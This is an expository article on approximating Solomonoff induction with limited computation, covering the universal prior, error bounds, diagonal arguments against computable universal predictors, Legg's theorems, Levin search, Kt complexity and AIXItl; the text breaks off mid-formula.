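# Approximating Solomonoff induction with limited computation

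## Solomonoff's ideal predictor and what a compute limit changes

Solomonoff induction is a general method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, developed it around 1960 and published it in 1964. Roughly, the method averages the predictions of every computer program that could have printed the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It assumes only that some computable process generated the data. Under that assumption, its total error over an endless sequence is finite, and small if the process has a short description, but no computer can carry out the method.

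Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, regression and other problems of inductive inference can be restated as predicting how a string continues. Here the string consists of bits, and the process that generates it is the *source*, written μ. A source may be deterministic, with only one possible output, or random, in which case $\mu(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with the string $x$. The *predictor* is the algorithm that gives a probability for the next bit, and its *compute budget* is the number of machine steps it may use for one prediction.

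### The reference machine and the universal prior

The construction starts from a monotone Turing machine, a variant of the standard idealised computer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes this machine as having a read-only input tape and a write-only output tape that each move in one direction, a working tape on which it can move back and forth, and a finite set of internal states. Because the output tape never moves back, the machine cannot retract a bit once it has printed it. It also does not have to halt, so a program may print forever.

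Some monotone machines are universal, meaning that when given the code of any other monotone machine T followed by an input for T, they print what T would print. Solomonoff's method fixes one universal machine in advance, the *reference machine* U, and measures the length of every program on it.

Now let coin flips fill the input tape of U. The *universal prior* $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$. The flips have a chance of $2^{-|p|}$ of starting with a particular program $p$ of $|p|$ bits, so

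$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over the minimal programs that make U print $x$, possibly with more to follow. "Minimal" means that $p$ stops printing $x$ if one removes bits from its end, and the condition prevents double counting. Rathmanner and Hutter explain the weights by padding. Take all input strings of some large length $\ell$ and treat them as equally likely. A program that needs only $|p|$ bits turns up in $2^{\ell-|p|}$ of them, with every possible filling of the unused space, and its share of the total is therefore $2^{-|p|}$. A program ten bits longer has 1/1,024 of the weight because that many fewer strings begin with it. The preference for simple explanations comes out of an even-handed treatment of inputs.

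After the data $x$, the predictor gives the next bit $b$ the probability $M(xb)/M(x)$. Suppose that only two programs still fit the data, one of 20 bits that prints 0 next and one of 23 bits that prints 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit is 1, the predictor permanently discards the shorter program.

Some programs print $x$ and then compute forever without printing anything more, so $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is smaller than $M(x)$, as *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* points out. Functions that lose probability in this way are semimeasures. Solomonoff corrected for the loss by dividing by $M(x0)+M(x1)$ instead of $M(x)$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that the corrected values are never lower than the original ones, so the accuracy guarantee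 below still holds.

### The same predictor as a mixture of sources

One can reach the same predictor without mentioning coin flips. List all the candidate sources ν, give each a prior weight $w_\nu$ near $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and average:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x).$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of ν, the length in bits of its shortest program on the reference machine. Bayes' rule updates this *mixture* of candidates after each bit by multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then rescaling the weights so that they again sum to one.

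A sum over deterministic programs agrees with an average over random sources because the coin flips on U's input tape can supply both a program and its random input. If the first flips spell the code of a machine T, the later flips serve as random input to T, and U then behaves as a random source. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the resulting inequality, $M(y) \ge 2^{-\ell}P_T(y)$, where $\ell$ is the length of T's code and $P_T(y)$ is the probability that T prints $y$ on random input. M therefore includes every random source that a monotone machine can generate, with a weight of at least $2^{-\ell}$.

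Rathmanner and Hutter state that $M$ and $\xi$ agree "within a constant factor". Sterkenburg's survey *Solomonoff induction* (2026) includes the sharper result that varying the universal machine gives exactly the same set of functions as varying the computable weights of the mixture.

The mixture has to include more than the computable probability distributions, because no program can list exactly those. It runs over all the semimeasures whose values some computation approaches from below, which a program can list. According to *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011), these semimeasures correspond to the monotone machines. The extra members take up some of the weight but don't otherwise weaken the guarantee.

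### From dominance to a bound on error

The proof that M predicts well is short, and most of the methods that replace M reuse some part of it.

It begins with *dominance*. The true source μ is one of the terms in the mixture, and none of the other terms is negative. Dropping them all leaves

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad\text{for every string } x.$$

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states this for every semimeasure in the class. (Depending on how one defines M, a constant factor may enter, which turns into an additive constant in the bounds that follow.)

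Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu).$$

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before. The left side is therefore the predictor's *log loss*, the sum of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. A predictor given the true source $\mu$ from the start would have a loss of $-\log_2\mu(x)$. M's loss is at most $K(\mu)$ bits higher, for every string of any length. The argument so far doesn't assume that the string was sampled from $\mu$, so a version of it still bounds regret when no hypothesis is true.

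When μ generates the data x, the expected logarithm of $\mu(x)/M(x)$ splits into one term per bit, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from using M's probabilities at that step instead of the true ones. In natural logarithms, the terms sum to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

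Finally, Pinsker's inequality converts divergence into ordinary error: for a single bit, the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, added over the outcomes 0 and 1, never exceed the divergence. Hence

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\big(\mu(b\mid x_{<t})-M(b\mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \le K(\mu)\ln 2 ,$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before time $t$.

If a source has a 100-bit description, M gives every string at least $2^{-100}$ of the probability that the source gives it. M's extra log loss is therefore at most 100 bits, and its total expected squared error is at most $100 \times 0.693$, or about 69, however long the sequence is. Some statements of the theorem count the error for only one of the two outcomes, which halves the bound. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) quote such a version in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*,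 and it gives about 35 here, plus a constant. So the forecast is off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 3,500 steps on average.

For a deterministic source, a bound on the total log loss also limits how many times M can guess wrong. Whenever M gives the wrong bit the larger probability, the right bit has a probability of at most one half, so the log loss rises by at least one bit. If the total loss is at most 100 bits, up to the constant, M can guess wrong at most 100 times, up to the same constant.

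Every predictor makes errors on a random source, so the mixture is compared with a predictor that knows μ. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) showed that if the expected number of errors is $L$ for the predictor that knows μ, it is at most $H+\sqrt{4LH+H^2}$ higher for the mixture, where $H$ is no greater than $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For the 100-bit source and $L = 10{,}000$, this allows about 1,740 additional errors. The excess grows no faster than the square root of $L$, so it becomes a smaller share of all errors as $L$ increases.

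Two limits of the guarantee have nothing to do with computation. The first is that it bounds the total error but not when the errors occur. A source can behave simply for a very long time and then switch to something else, and the bits that describe the switch count towards $K(\mu)$ from the outset. Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on future error alone, which depends on how much more information is needed to describe the source given the data so far. In their example, a picture of about a million bits repeats endlessly. The bound on total error is about 693,000, but after one copy of the picture the bound on future error is very small.

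The classical bound also depends on the complexity of the whole source, even when only part of its output needs to be predicted. In a stream of film files, each followed by a label for colour or black-and-white, the labelling rule is simple but the films are not, so $K(\mu)$ is huge and the bound is of little use for predicting the labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov studied this case. They showed that when a computable pattern fixes some bits of an otherwise arbitrary sequence, the sum of M's errors on those bits can be infinite. The sum of squared errors is finite, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. For labels from a classifier that runs within a fixed computable time limit, their bound grows only polynomially with the length of the classifier's program.

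### Why no machine can compute M

Computing $M(x)$ exactly would mean finding every program that prints $x$. Leike and Hutter describe how to approximate it by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total each time a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The total never decreases, and it converges to $M(x)$.

There is no way to know how far the lower estimate is below the true value. A short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print $x$ on the next step or never print it, and no general method can determine which. There is therefore no matching upper estimate.

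Predictions are harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such totals. If the running total is $3\times2^{-20}$ for $x0$ and $2^{-20}$ for $x1$, the current forecast gives 0 a probability of 75%. If a 15-bit program then prints $x1$, it adds $2^{-15}$, or $32\times2^{-20}$, to the second total, and the forecast for 1 jumps from 25% to 92%. Later programs may reverse it again. Leike and Hutter proved that no algorithm can approximate the conditional probabilities of M from below. They are only *limit-computable*, which means that an algorithm can produce answers that settle on the right value, but there is no way to tell when they are close. A cleverer algorithm would not help, since for any computable predictor one can construct a computable source on which it fails.

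Rathmanner and Hutter are not very worried about this. Perfect chess by exhaustive search is computable but still infeasible, so chess programs use approximations, and they likewise see M as a gold standard for practical methods to imitate. Sterkenburg sees a more serious problem, because anyone who uses M has to stop the approximation at some point and issue a forecast. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the predictor in use is itself computable and no longer has the universal guarantee.

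Sterkenburg has the stronger argument about guarantees. An ideal can be worth imitating, but a theorem about M need not hold for a computation of M stopped after a million steps. The chess comparison also makes M seem somewhat easier to approximate than it is. An exhaustive chess search has a known finite size, whereas no computable formula gives a number of steps after which the forecast is sure to be within, say, one percentage point of M's.

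### What depends on the choice of reference machine

The lengths above are measured on U and would differ on another universal machine V. If an interpreter for U takes $c$ bits on V, then any source takes at most $c$ bits more on V than on U. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, the 100-bit source takes at most 1,100 bits on V, and the bound on total squared error rises from 69 to about 762. The new bound is still finite and doesn't depend on the amount of data, so the difference per prediction becomes negligible over a long enough sequence.

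Over a short sequence, the choice of universal machine may be the only thing that matters. For any string, however complicated, some universal machine can produce it from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological, much like a computer with a long arbitrary number wired into its hardware. They suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine that everyone accepts. They concede that no such reference machine has been agreed on, and that choosing the "most natural" machine as the reference would be circular.

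Sterkenburg argues that for any two versions of M, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. (A computable source generates such sequences with probability zero, because both versions converge to the true probabilities on its typical output.) Sterkenburg also argues that choosing a machine amounts to choosing prior weights, so the choice is as open to the charge of subjectivity as any other prior. That seems right, and the guarantee does not remove the difficulty, because it only limits the loss from a bad choice, and that limit might exceed the amount of data one will ever have.

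With a compute limit, the choice of machine also matters because an interpreter takes time as well as space on the tape. A source that fits within a given number of steps on one machine may not fit on another.

### Bits are not steps

The derivation places no limit on running time. Dominance requires the source to appear in the sum with a positive weight, and the remaining steps are algebra and averages. Goldberg and colleagues make the same observation about Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the length of the shortest program without limiting how long that program runs. They add that the theory's properties do not automatically carry over when efficiency is required. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), methods in Solomonoff's style typically have to evaluate Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable without a time limit and can still require a prohibitive amount of computation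 with one.

A cellular automaton can take many steps to produce data even when its rule takes only a few bits to specify. Suppose 1,000 cells form a ring, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every tick, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three bits have eight possible combinations, so a table of eight bits specifies the whole rule. An observer records the same cell after every million ticks, and those recordings are the data. The source performs 1,000 × 1,000,000, or a billion, cell updates to produce each recorded bit.

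Suppose this source takes 100 bits to describe on a convenient reference machine: 8 for the rule, 64 for a starting pattern on a ring of zeros, and 28 for the simulator and the recording interval. M then makes at most about 100 wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs. If the observer instead records only once every trillion ticks, the program needs just a few more bits to express the longer interval. If it needs five, the bound on total squared error rises from 69 to 73, while each bit of data takes a million times as much computation to generate.

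What a real predictor can do with this automaton depends on how its compute budget compares with that billion updates per bit.

**The predictor can run the source many times over.** Suppose the budget is $10^{15}$ updates per prediction, enough to run a million candidate automata. The predictor can then keep a mixture of candidates and reweight them by Bayes' rule. If only 19 bits of the starting pattern are unknown, all 524,288 possibilities fit within the budget. With equal initial weights, the dominance argument bounds the total squared error by $19\ln 2$, about 13. But if the rule and the whole pattern are unknown, there are $2^{72}$ possibilities, about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$, and the predictor can try only a tiny fraction of them even though it is much faster than its source.

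**The predictor can run the source about once.** Here the budget is a billion updates or slightly more, enough to simulate one candidate automaton as the data arrive. If that candidate is the right one, the predictions are perfect. If not, the predictor has no compute left to test another, and testing one proposed late would first require simulating the entire history from the starting pattern.

**The predictor cannot simulate the source in time.** Its budget of a million updates covers only a thousandth of the interval before the next recording is due. If the predictor is given the exact rule and starting pattern, it has nothing left to learn about the source, and the classical bound, which counts only missing description, falls to nearly zero. These facts determine the next bit, but the predictor cannot work it out by simulation before it has to assign a probability.

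However, simulation is not always necessary. Under one of the 256 possible rules, each new cell is the sum of its two neighbours, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Running this rule for $2^k$ ticks has the same effect as replacing each cell with the sum, under the same addition, of the cells $2^k$ places to its left and right. A million is a sum of seven powers of two, so seven such jumps cover a million ticks. They take about 7,000 cell updates, compared with a billion for simulation, so a predictor that has found this shortcut stays well within its compute limit. No comparable shortcut is known for an arbitrary rule. Every rule's description is eight bits long, so its length doesn't indicate whether a shortcut exists.

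## Why no computable predictor can succeed on every computable source

M's guarantee covers every computable source, but M itself is not computable. No computable predictor has an equally wide guarantee, even with worse constants, because for any computable predictor one can write a program that always outputs the bit to which that predictor gives the lower probability.

### The diagonal argument

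Given a computable predictor $p$, we can build an infinite binary sequence one bit at a time. At each step, starting with the empty string, we run $p$ on the bits output so far and output the bit to which it gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. Mathematicians call such constructions diagonal, after Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence, which changes the $n$th digit of the $n$th entry.

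The source is computable because the procedure is a program consisting of $p$'s code and a few instructions for comparing two numbers and printing a bit. At every step, $p$ assigns probability at most one half to the bit that occurs, so its log loss grows by at least one bit per step. Anyone who used $p$ to guess the likelier bit would be wrong whenever the two probabilities differ.

M predicts the same source well. If $p$ takes 5,000 bits to write down and the extra instructions take 50, the source can be described in 5,050 bits, and M makes at most about 5,050 wrong guesses however long the sequence runs. After a million bits of the sequence, $p$ has a log loss of at least a million bits.

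Take a predictor that only counts frequencies. After $n$ bits, of which $k$ were ones, it gives 1 the probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The construction then begins like this:

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit from the source | Probability the predictor gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
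| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The source alternates between 0 and 1. Over these six bits, the predictor's log loss is about 7.1, compared with 6 for a predictor that always assigns each bit probability one half.

One could repair the predictor by keeping separate counts of what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. The repaired version soon predicts 010101… almost perfectly, but it has its own diagonal sequence, which begins 001 and then repeats 0011 forever. A predictor that counts what follows each pair of bits can learn that sequence, but it has a different diagonal sequence. Every repair produces a new computable predictor, so the same construction applies to it.

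Randomised predictors also fail on some computable sources. Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a source can calculate the probability that such a predictor will guess 1, as precisely as needed, and output the bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor is then right no more than about half the time. Legg also cites V'yugin's stronger result that an efficient randomised procedure can, with high probability, produce a sequence that no computable forecasting system predicts.

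### The same argument with a time limit

A source needs only slightly more computation than a predictor to defeat it. Suppose $p$ takes at most $t(n)$ steps to make its $n$th prediction. The diagonal source takes at most those $t(n)$ steps to produce its $n$th bit, plus a few more to compare the probabilities and print the bit. If $p$ takes $n^2$ steps for the $n$th prediction, the source produces its first $n$ bits in roughly $n^3/3$ steps.

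A predictor that runs in polynomial time therefore fails on some polynomial-time source, so any predictor that succeeds on every such source must take longer than polynomial time. Legg notes that the same reasoning applies to memory and any other resource, provided that reversing a single bit uses little of that resource. Speed priors, covered in a later section, are an example. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) showed that these priors predict every deterministic polynomial-time source but that no polynomial-time algorithm computes them.

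The argument shows that the predictor needs more computation than the sources it covers, but not how much more. For sources with programs of up to 100 bits that use at most a billion steps per bit, running every program side by side would take about $2.5\times10^{30}$ times as much work as running one. The diagonal argument rules out short predictors that are slightly faster than the slowest of these sources, but it leaves open whether a predictor could succeed on all of them with far less computation than running every program. Pseudorandomness provides evidence that there is often no such predictor, as the later section on cryptography explains.

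### Putnam's case against Carnap

The argument entered the study of induction through philosophy. Rudolf Carnap wanted an inductive logic that would assign a "degree of confirmation" to any hypothesis given any evidence. In 1963 Hilary Putnam objected that such a logic would amount to the design of a "cleverest possible" learning machine, and that no such machine can exist. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), reconstructs the objection as a conflict between two requirements. The method should eventually give each next observation a probability above one half whenever a computable pattern is true, since good scientists would detect the pattern sooner or later. The method should also be computable, or it would hardly count as a method. (Putnam's original version of the second requirement was weaker. It asked only that one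 could compute how many further confirming observations would lift the probability above one half.)

Putnam's example was the hypothesis that the objects at prime-numbered positions in a series are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish this law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods had to be able to establish it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He would consider only "laws of finite span", under which the probability of a symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it.

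Putnam had the stronger argument about universality, because Carnap's restriction excludes the prime-number pattern even though a short, fast program can print it. But the restriction was a reasonable way to get a method that works, and most of the practical methods in later sections also restrict their hypotheses, though to a larger class.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument. They consider hypotheses in the order people propose them and use the first one that the data have not refuted. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this procedure eventually settles on it. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour objected in 1994 that this depends on where the proposals come from. No program can list all and only the computable hypotheses, so a list that omits none must come from something uncomputable. Sterkenburg adds that a Bayesian mixture with access to the same list would learn just as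 well. For any computable source, some computable mixture includes and learns it, but no single computable mixture learns them all. Putnam's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer his scientists' procedure to Carnap's probabilities.

More expressive hypotheses make the conflict worse. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies probabilities for all statements in a language that includes arithmetic. If every truth about the standard whole numbers must have probability 1, the probabilities define arithmetical truth. Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, so it cannot define these probabilities either, and they are therefore far from computable. A weaker system in the paper, based on what is provable, allows probabilities that arithmetic can define, but these are still not computable.

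### What an approximation of M loses and keeps

Solomonoff's construction does not avoid Putnam's dilemma. Some semimeasures that can be approximated from below dominate all the others in that class, and M is one of them. But a forecast is a ratio of two values of M, and Leike and Hutter showed that this ratio cannot be approximated from below. Sterkenburg's survey gives a short diagonal proof. If a program could compute rising lower estimates of M's forecasts, it could search for a number of 1s after which the estimate for another 1 exceeds one half, print that many 1s and then a 0, and repeat from there. Each search would end, because M's probability for another 1 approaches one on any sequence that consists of 1s from some point on. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often, which contradicts its guarantee.

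A program that stops computing M after a number of steps set by a formula is a computable predictor, so it loses at least one bit per prediction on its own diagonal source. Every such program has a diagonal source, though a formula that allows more steps changes which source it is and generally makes that source slower to run.

Sterkenburg further argues that calling a method an approximation of M tells us almost nothing about it. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits under which that predictor counts as an approximation. The theory doesn't rank approximations by their performance on realistic amounts of data either. Sterkenburg also reports a dilemma raised by the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders of M answer the objection that it is uncomputable by pointing to approximations, and the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by pointing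 out that different versions converge in the long run. They can't combine these answers, because two computable approximations need not converge to each other, even on data from a computable source.

These objections are right about universality, but much of the mathematics still holds, because the dominance argument does not require the mixture to contain every computable source. If a mixture gives predictor $i$ weight $w_i$, its log loss exceeds that of predictor $i$ by at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits on every finite sequence. With 1,024 predictors of equal weight, the regret relative to any of them is at most 10 bits. If all 1,024 are computable, so is the mixture.

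This bound holds even on the mixture's own diagonal sequence. After $n$ steps the mixture has lost at least $n$ bits, and since it is never more than 10 bits worse than any member, each of the 1,024 predictors has lost at least $n-10$ bits. A guarantee relative to a class does not limit how badly the best member can do, so its usefulness depends on whether some member suits the data. Sterkenburg concludes that one should think hard about which assumptions a method builds in, instead of aiming for universality. That seems right for anyone with limited compute, although the proof technique still comes from Solomonoff's theory.

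### Legg's theorem on short predictors

A weaker goal is to learn all the simple computable sources, rather than every computable source. Legg showed that a predictor that learns every deterministic source with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most $n$ bits must itself have a complexity of at least $n$ bits, up to a constant. A predictor learns a source if it makes no more errors after some point. The bound holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

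The proof reuses the diagonal source, on which the predictor $p$ fails. This source has complexity at most $K(p)+c$, where $K(p)$ is the complexity of $p$ and $c$ covers the few extra instructions needed to build the source from $p$. If $p$ learns every source of complexity at most $n$ bits, the diagonal source must have complexity greater than $n$, so $K(p)+c>n$.

A predictor of about that complexity exists. Let $h$ be the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that print forever. The predictor stores $h$. After seeing $k$ bits, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits, then predicts the next bit using the first of those $h$ whose output matches the data. Once $k$ is large enough, only the programs that print forever can print $k+1$ bits, so the program generating the data is among those $h$. Storing $h$ takes about $n+2\log_2 n$ bits,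 or roughly 114 for $n=100$.

The predictor is complex because it stores $h$. No short program can compute $h$ for large $n$, because knowing $h$ would let us determine which programs never stop printing. No amount of data from the source would be enough to determine $h$ either.

The theorem allows a short predictor to learn some very complex sources. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, even if a million patternless bits come first. But no short predictor can learn every source up to a complexity well above its own. For example, a predictor of 8 million bits, or one megabyte, must fail on some source whose complexity is little more than 8 million bits.

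Legg also showed that mathematicians could not verify very powerful predictors. In any consistent formal system, once $n$ passes some limit, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every source of up to $n$ bits. The limit is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. For $n$ = 1,000,000, that program would need only some fixed code and the 20 bits it takes to write $n$, so the predictor would have a far shorter description than the theorem allows.

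Legg concluded from this that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Another of Legg's results limits that conclusion. One short, fixed predictor learns every source that, from some point on, prints its $n$th bit within $2^n$ steps. After $n$ bits of data, it runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, finds the first one that reproduces the data and prints a further bit, and predicts that bit. The sources that force a predictor to be complex are therefore slower than this, and they would have to be slower still if a faster-growing computable function replaced $2^n$. A short predictor is enough for data produced in a feasible time, but its running time is the difficulty. After only 30 bits, Legg's predictor may need about $4.6\times10^{18}$ steps for the next forecast.

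## Running every program under a time schedule

Legg's predictor gives every program the same number of steps, regardless of length. In 1973, Leonid Levin had published a more efficient way to divide the time. His universal search, usually called *Levin search*, runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of $|p|$ bits a fraction $2^{-|p|}$ of the computing time, so each extra bit halves a program's speed.

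Levin designed this search for inversion problems, where the task is to find some $y$ with $g(y)=x$, given a fast function $g$ and a value $x$. Factoring is an example, since multiplying two numbers is easy but finding them from their product is hard. The search computes $g$ on each program's output and stops at the first output $y$ for which $g(y)=x$. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, states that if some program $p$ solves the problem, the search takes at most $2^{|p|}$ times as long as running $p$ and checking its answer. Nobody has to know $p$ in advance. Finding a program that prints a given string is also an inversion problem, because checking an output only requires comparing it with the string.

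### The FAST schedule and Kt complexity

A single processor can run the search in phases, on a schedule that Filan and colleagues call FAST. In phase $i$, every program $p$ whose length $|p|$ is at most $i$ bits runs for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. In phase 3, for instance, each 1-bit program runs for four steps, each 2-bit program for two and each 3-bit program for one.

There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so the programs of each length together take $2^n \times 2^{i-n} = 2^i$ steps, and phase $i$ takes $i\,2^i$. Call the total for $k$ phases $S$. Doubling $S$ and subtracting the original sum cancels most of the terms:

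$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,2^i = k\,2^{k+1} - (2+4+\dots+2^k) = 2^{k+1}(k-1)+2 .$$

A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps to print the data finishes in phase 20, the first phase with $2^{i-10}\ge 1{,}000$. By the end of that phase, the search has used about 40 million steps in total. A 20-bit program with the same running time finishes in phase 30, as does a 10-bit program that needs a million steps. By the end of phase 30, the total is about 62 billion steps.

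Restarting every program in every phase only about doubles the work, because the last phase accounts for about half the total. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* also avoids the factor $k-1$. It gives program $q$ at most $P(q)\,T$ steps, where $P$ is a probability distribution over programs, and doubles $T$ after each phase. Since the probabilities sum to at most one, a phase never takes more than $T$ steps. If the 10-bit program has probability 1/1,024, the search reaches it within about 2.1 million steps instead of 40 million. However, programs of all lengths now share a total probability of one, so they cannot all have a probability of $2^{-|p|}$ unless they use a somewhat longer code.

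The number of the phase in which a program finishes measures its length and running time together. A program that needs $t$ steps finishes in phase $i$ or earlier exactly when $t\le 2^{i-|p|}$, or equivalently when $|p|+\log_2 t\le i$. The left-hand side is the program's *Kt cost*, and the *Kt complexity* of a string is the lowest Kt cost of any program that prints it:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\,|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\,\}.$$

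One more bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because one can run the phases until some program prints $x$ and then compare the programs that succeeded in that phase. (A later section turns this cost into the prior weights of two speed priors, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and $S_{Kt}$.)

### How the overhead compares with the source's running time

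The search takes at most about $2^{|p|}$ times as long as the best program $p$. Computer scientists often call this factor a constant because it doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it accounts for most of the computation when a predictor has a limited compute budget.

The earlier cellular automaton has a 100-bit description and takes a billion updates to produce each recorded bit. If each update counts as one step, its program has a Kt complexity of about 130 for the first bit. FAST completes phase 130 after about $3.5\times10^{41}$ steps, which is $3.5\times10^{32}$ times as many as the automaton itself uses. The program also has to reproduce the whole record, so a thousandfold increase in data adds another ten phases.

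A predictor with a million times the source's compute, or $10^{15}$ steps, can complete 43 phases. In phase 43, only programs of at most 13 bits get a billion steps. Even a one-bit program that needs a billion steps would have to wait until phase 31, by which time the search has used about 129 billion steps. The method therefore fails well before the budget falls to the source's own running time.

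### From a matching program to a forecast

A program that passes the check solves an inversion problem, but in prediction the check covers only past data, so a program that passes can still forecast the next bit wrongly. A predictor could run FAST until some program prints all the data and one more bit, then forecast that bit. Each wrong forecast eliminates a program, so the number of errors is at most the number of programs the schedule tries before a correct one. That number can double with each extra bit in the correct program's length, whereas the mixture's error bound only increases by one.

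*A computable version of Solomonoff induction*, an informal proposal, has the same difficulty. Its method tries Turing machines in order, sets aside those that have printed nothing yet, and gives these a little more time in each round. If the method keeps only one machine that fits the data, it reaches a correct machine soonest, but just before that it assigns probability zero to the actual next bit, which makes the log loss infinite. The proposed fix is to keep as many fitting machines as memory and compute allow. This is in effect a mixture again, and every machine in it uses part of the budget.

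Random sources cause a different problem, because a program that prints random data exactly has to contain the randomness. If a source prints independent bits that are 1 with probability 0.9, each bit of data adds about 0.47 bits to the shortest program, or about 94 bits after 200 observations. The search then takes more than $2^{94}$ steps, even though the source is simple to describe. The search has to use programs that compute probabilities instead, and compare them by log loss. No output then counts as the solution, so the search has no stopping condition.

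### Fixed limits on length and time

The simplest alternative is to run every program of at most $l$ bits for at most $t$ steps, for some chosen $l$ and $t$. There are $2^{l+1}-2$ such programs, so the total running time is of order $t\,2^l$.

With limits of 20 bits and 1,000 steps, this method takes about 2.1 billion steps and finds both programs from the earlier example. FAST needs only 40 million steps for the shorter one but 62 billion for the longer. Fixed limits therefore require less computation if one already knows roughly how long and slow the right program is. They miss a program of 21 bits, or one that needs 1,001 steps, whereas FAST would eventually reach both. A mixture of the programs within the limits still has a guarantee relative to the best of them, which a later section examines.

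The best-known method of this type is AIXItl, which Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000. It is a computable version of AIXI, an ideal agent that predicts the consequences of its actions with a form of Solomonoff induction and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In each cycle of observation and action, AIXItl runs all policies (programs that choose actions) of at most $l$ bits for at most $t$ steps each, and takes the action that the best one outputs.

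Each policy in AIXItl outputs an estimate of its own value along with its action. AIXItl uses these estimates to decide which policy is best, because running a policy for $t$ steps doesn't reveal its long-run reward. Since a bad policy could output a very high estimate, AIXItl admits only those for which it can find a proof, of at most $l_P$ bits, that the policy never overestimates its own value. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, this preparation takes of order $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ steps, and each cycle afterwards takes of order $t\,2^l$.

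*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains why AIXItl uses so much computation. Ideally, an agent would use only $t$ steps per cycle and do at least as well as every program that uses $t$ steps. Such an agent may not exist, for much the same diagonal reason that limits predictors, so AIXItl uses about $2^l$ times as much computation as each program it has to match.

*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that any $l$ large enough to describe a person's surroundings makes $2^l$ infeasibly large. A variant that Susumu Katayama proposed in 2019 has the same problem. It drops the fixed length limit and stops reading a program at an arbitrary point, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of bits read.

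### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter found a way to remove the large multiplicative factor for any problem with a formal specification, such as a slow program that computes the right answer. The idea, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) puts it, is to search the space of proofs instead of the space of programs. Three processes run in parallel:

- One process uses 10% of the time to list all proofs. When a proof shows that some program $p$ always agrees with the specification and never takes longer than a formula $t_p$ allows, the process adds the pair to a list.
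- Another 10% goes to evaluating the formulas on the list for the input $x$ at hand and recording which program has the lowest time bound so far.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, switching whenever a better program appears.

Once the right program is in place, the doubling runs add up to at most four times its time bound. The process that runs it has only 80% of the machine, and $4/0.8=5$. For every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time is therefore at most

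$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p ,$$

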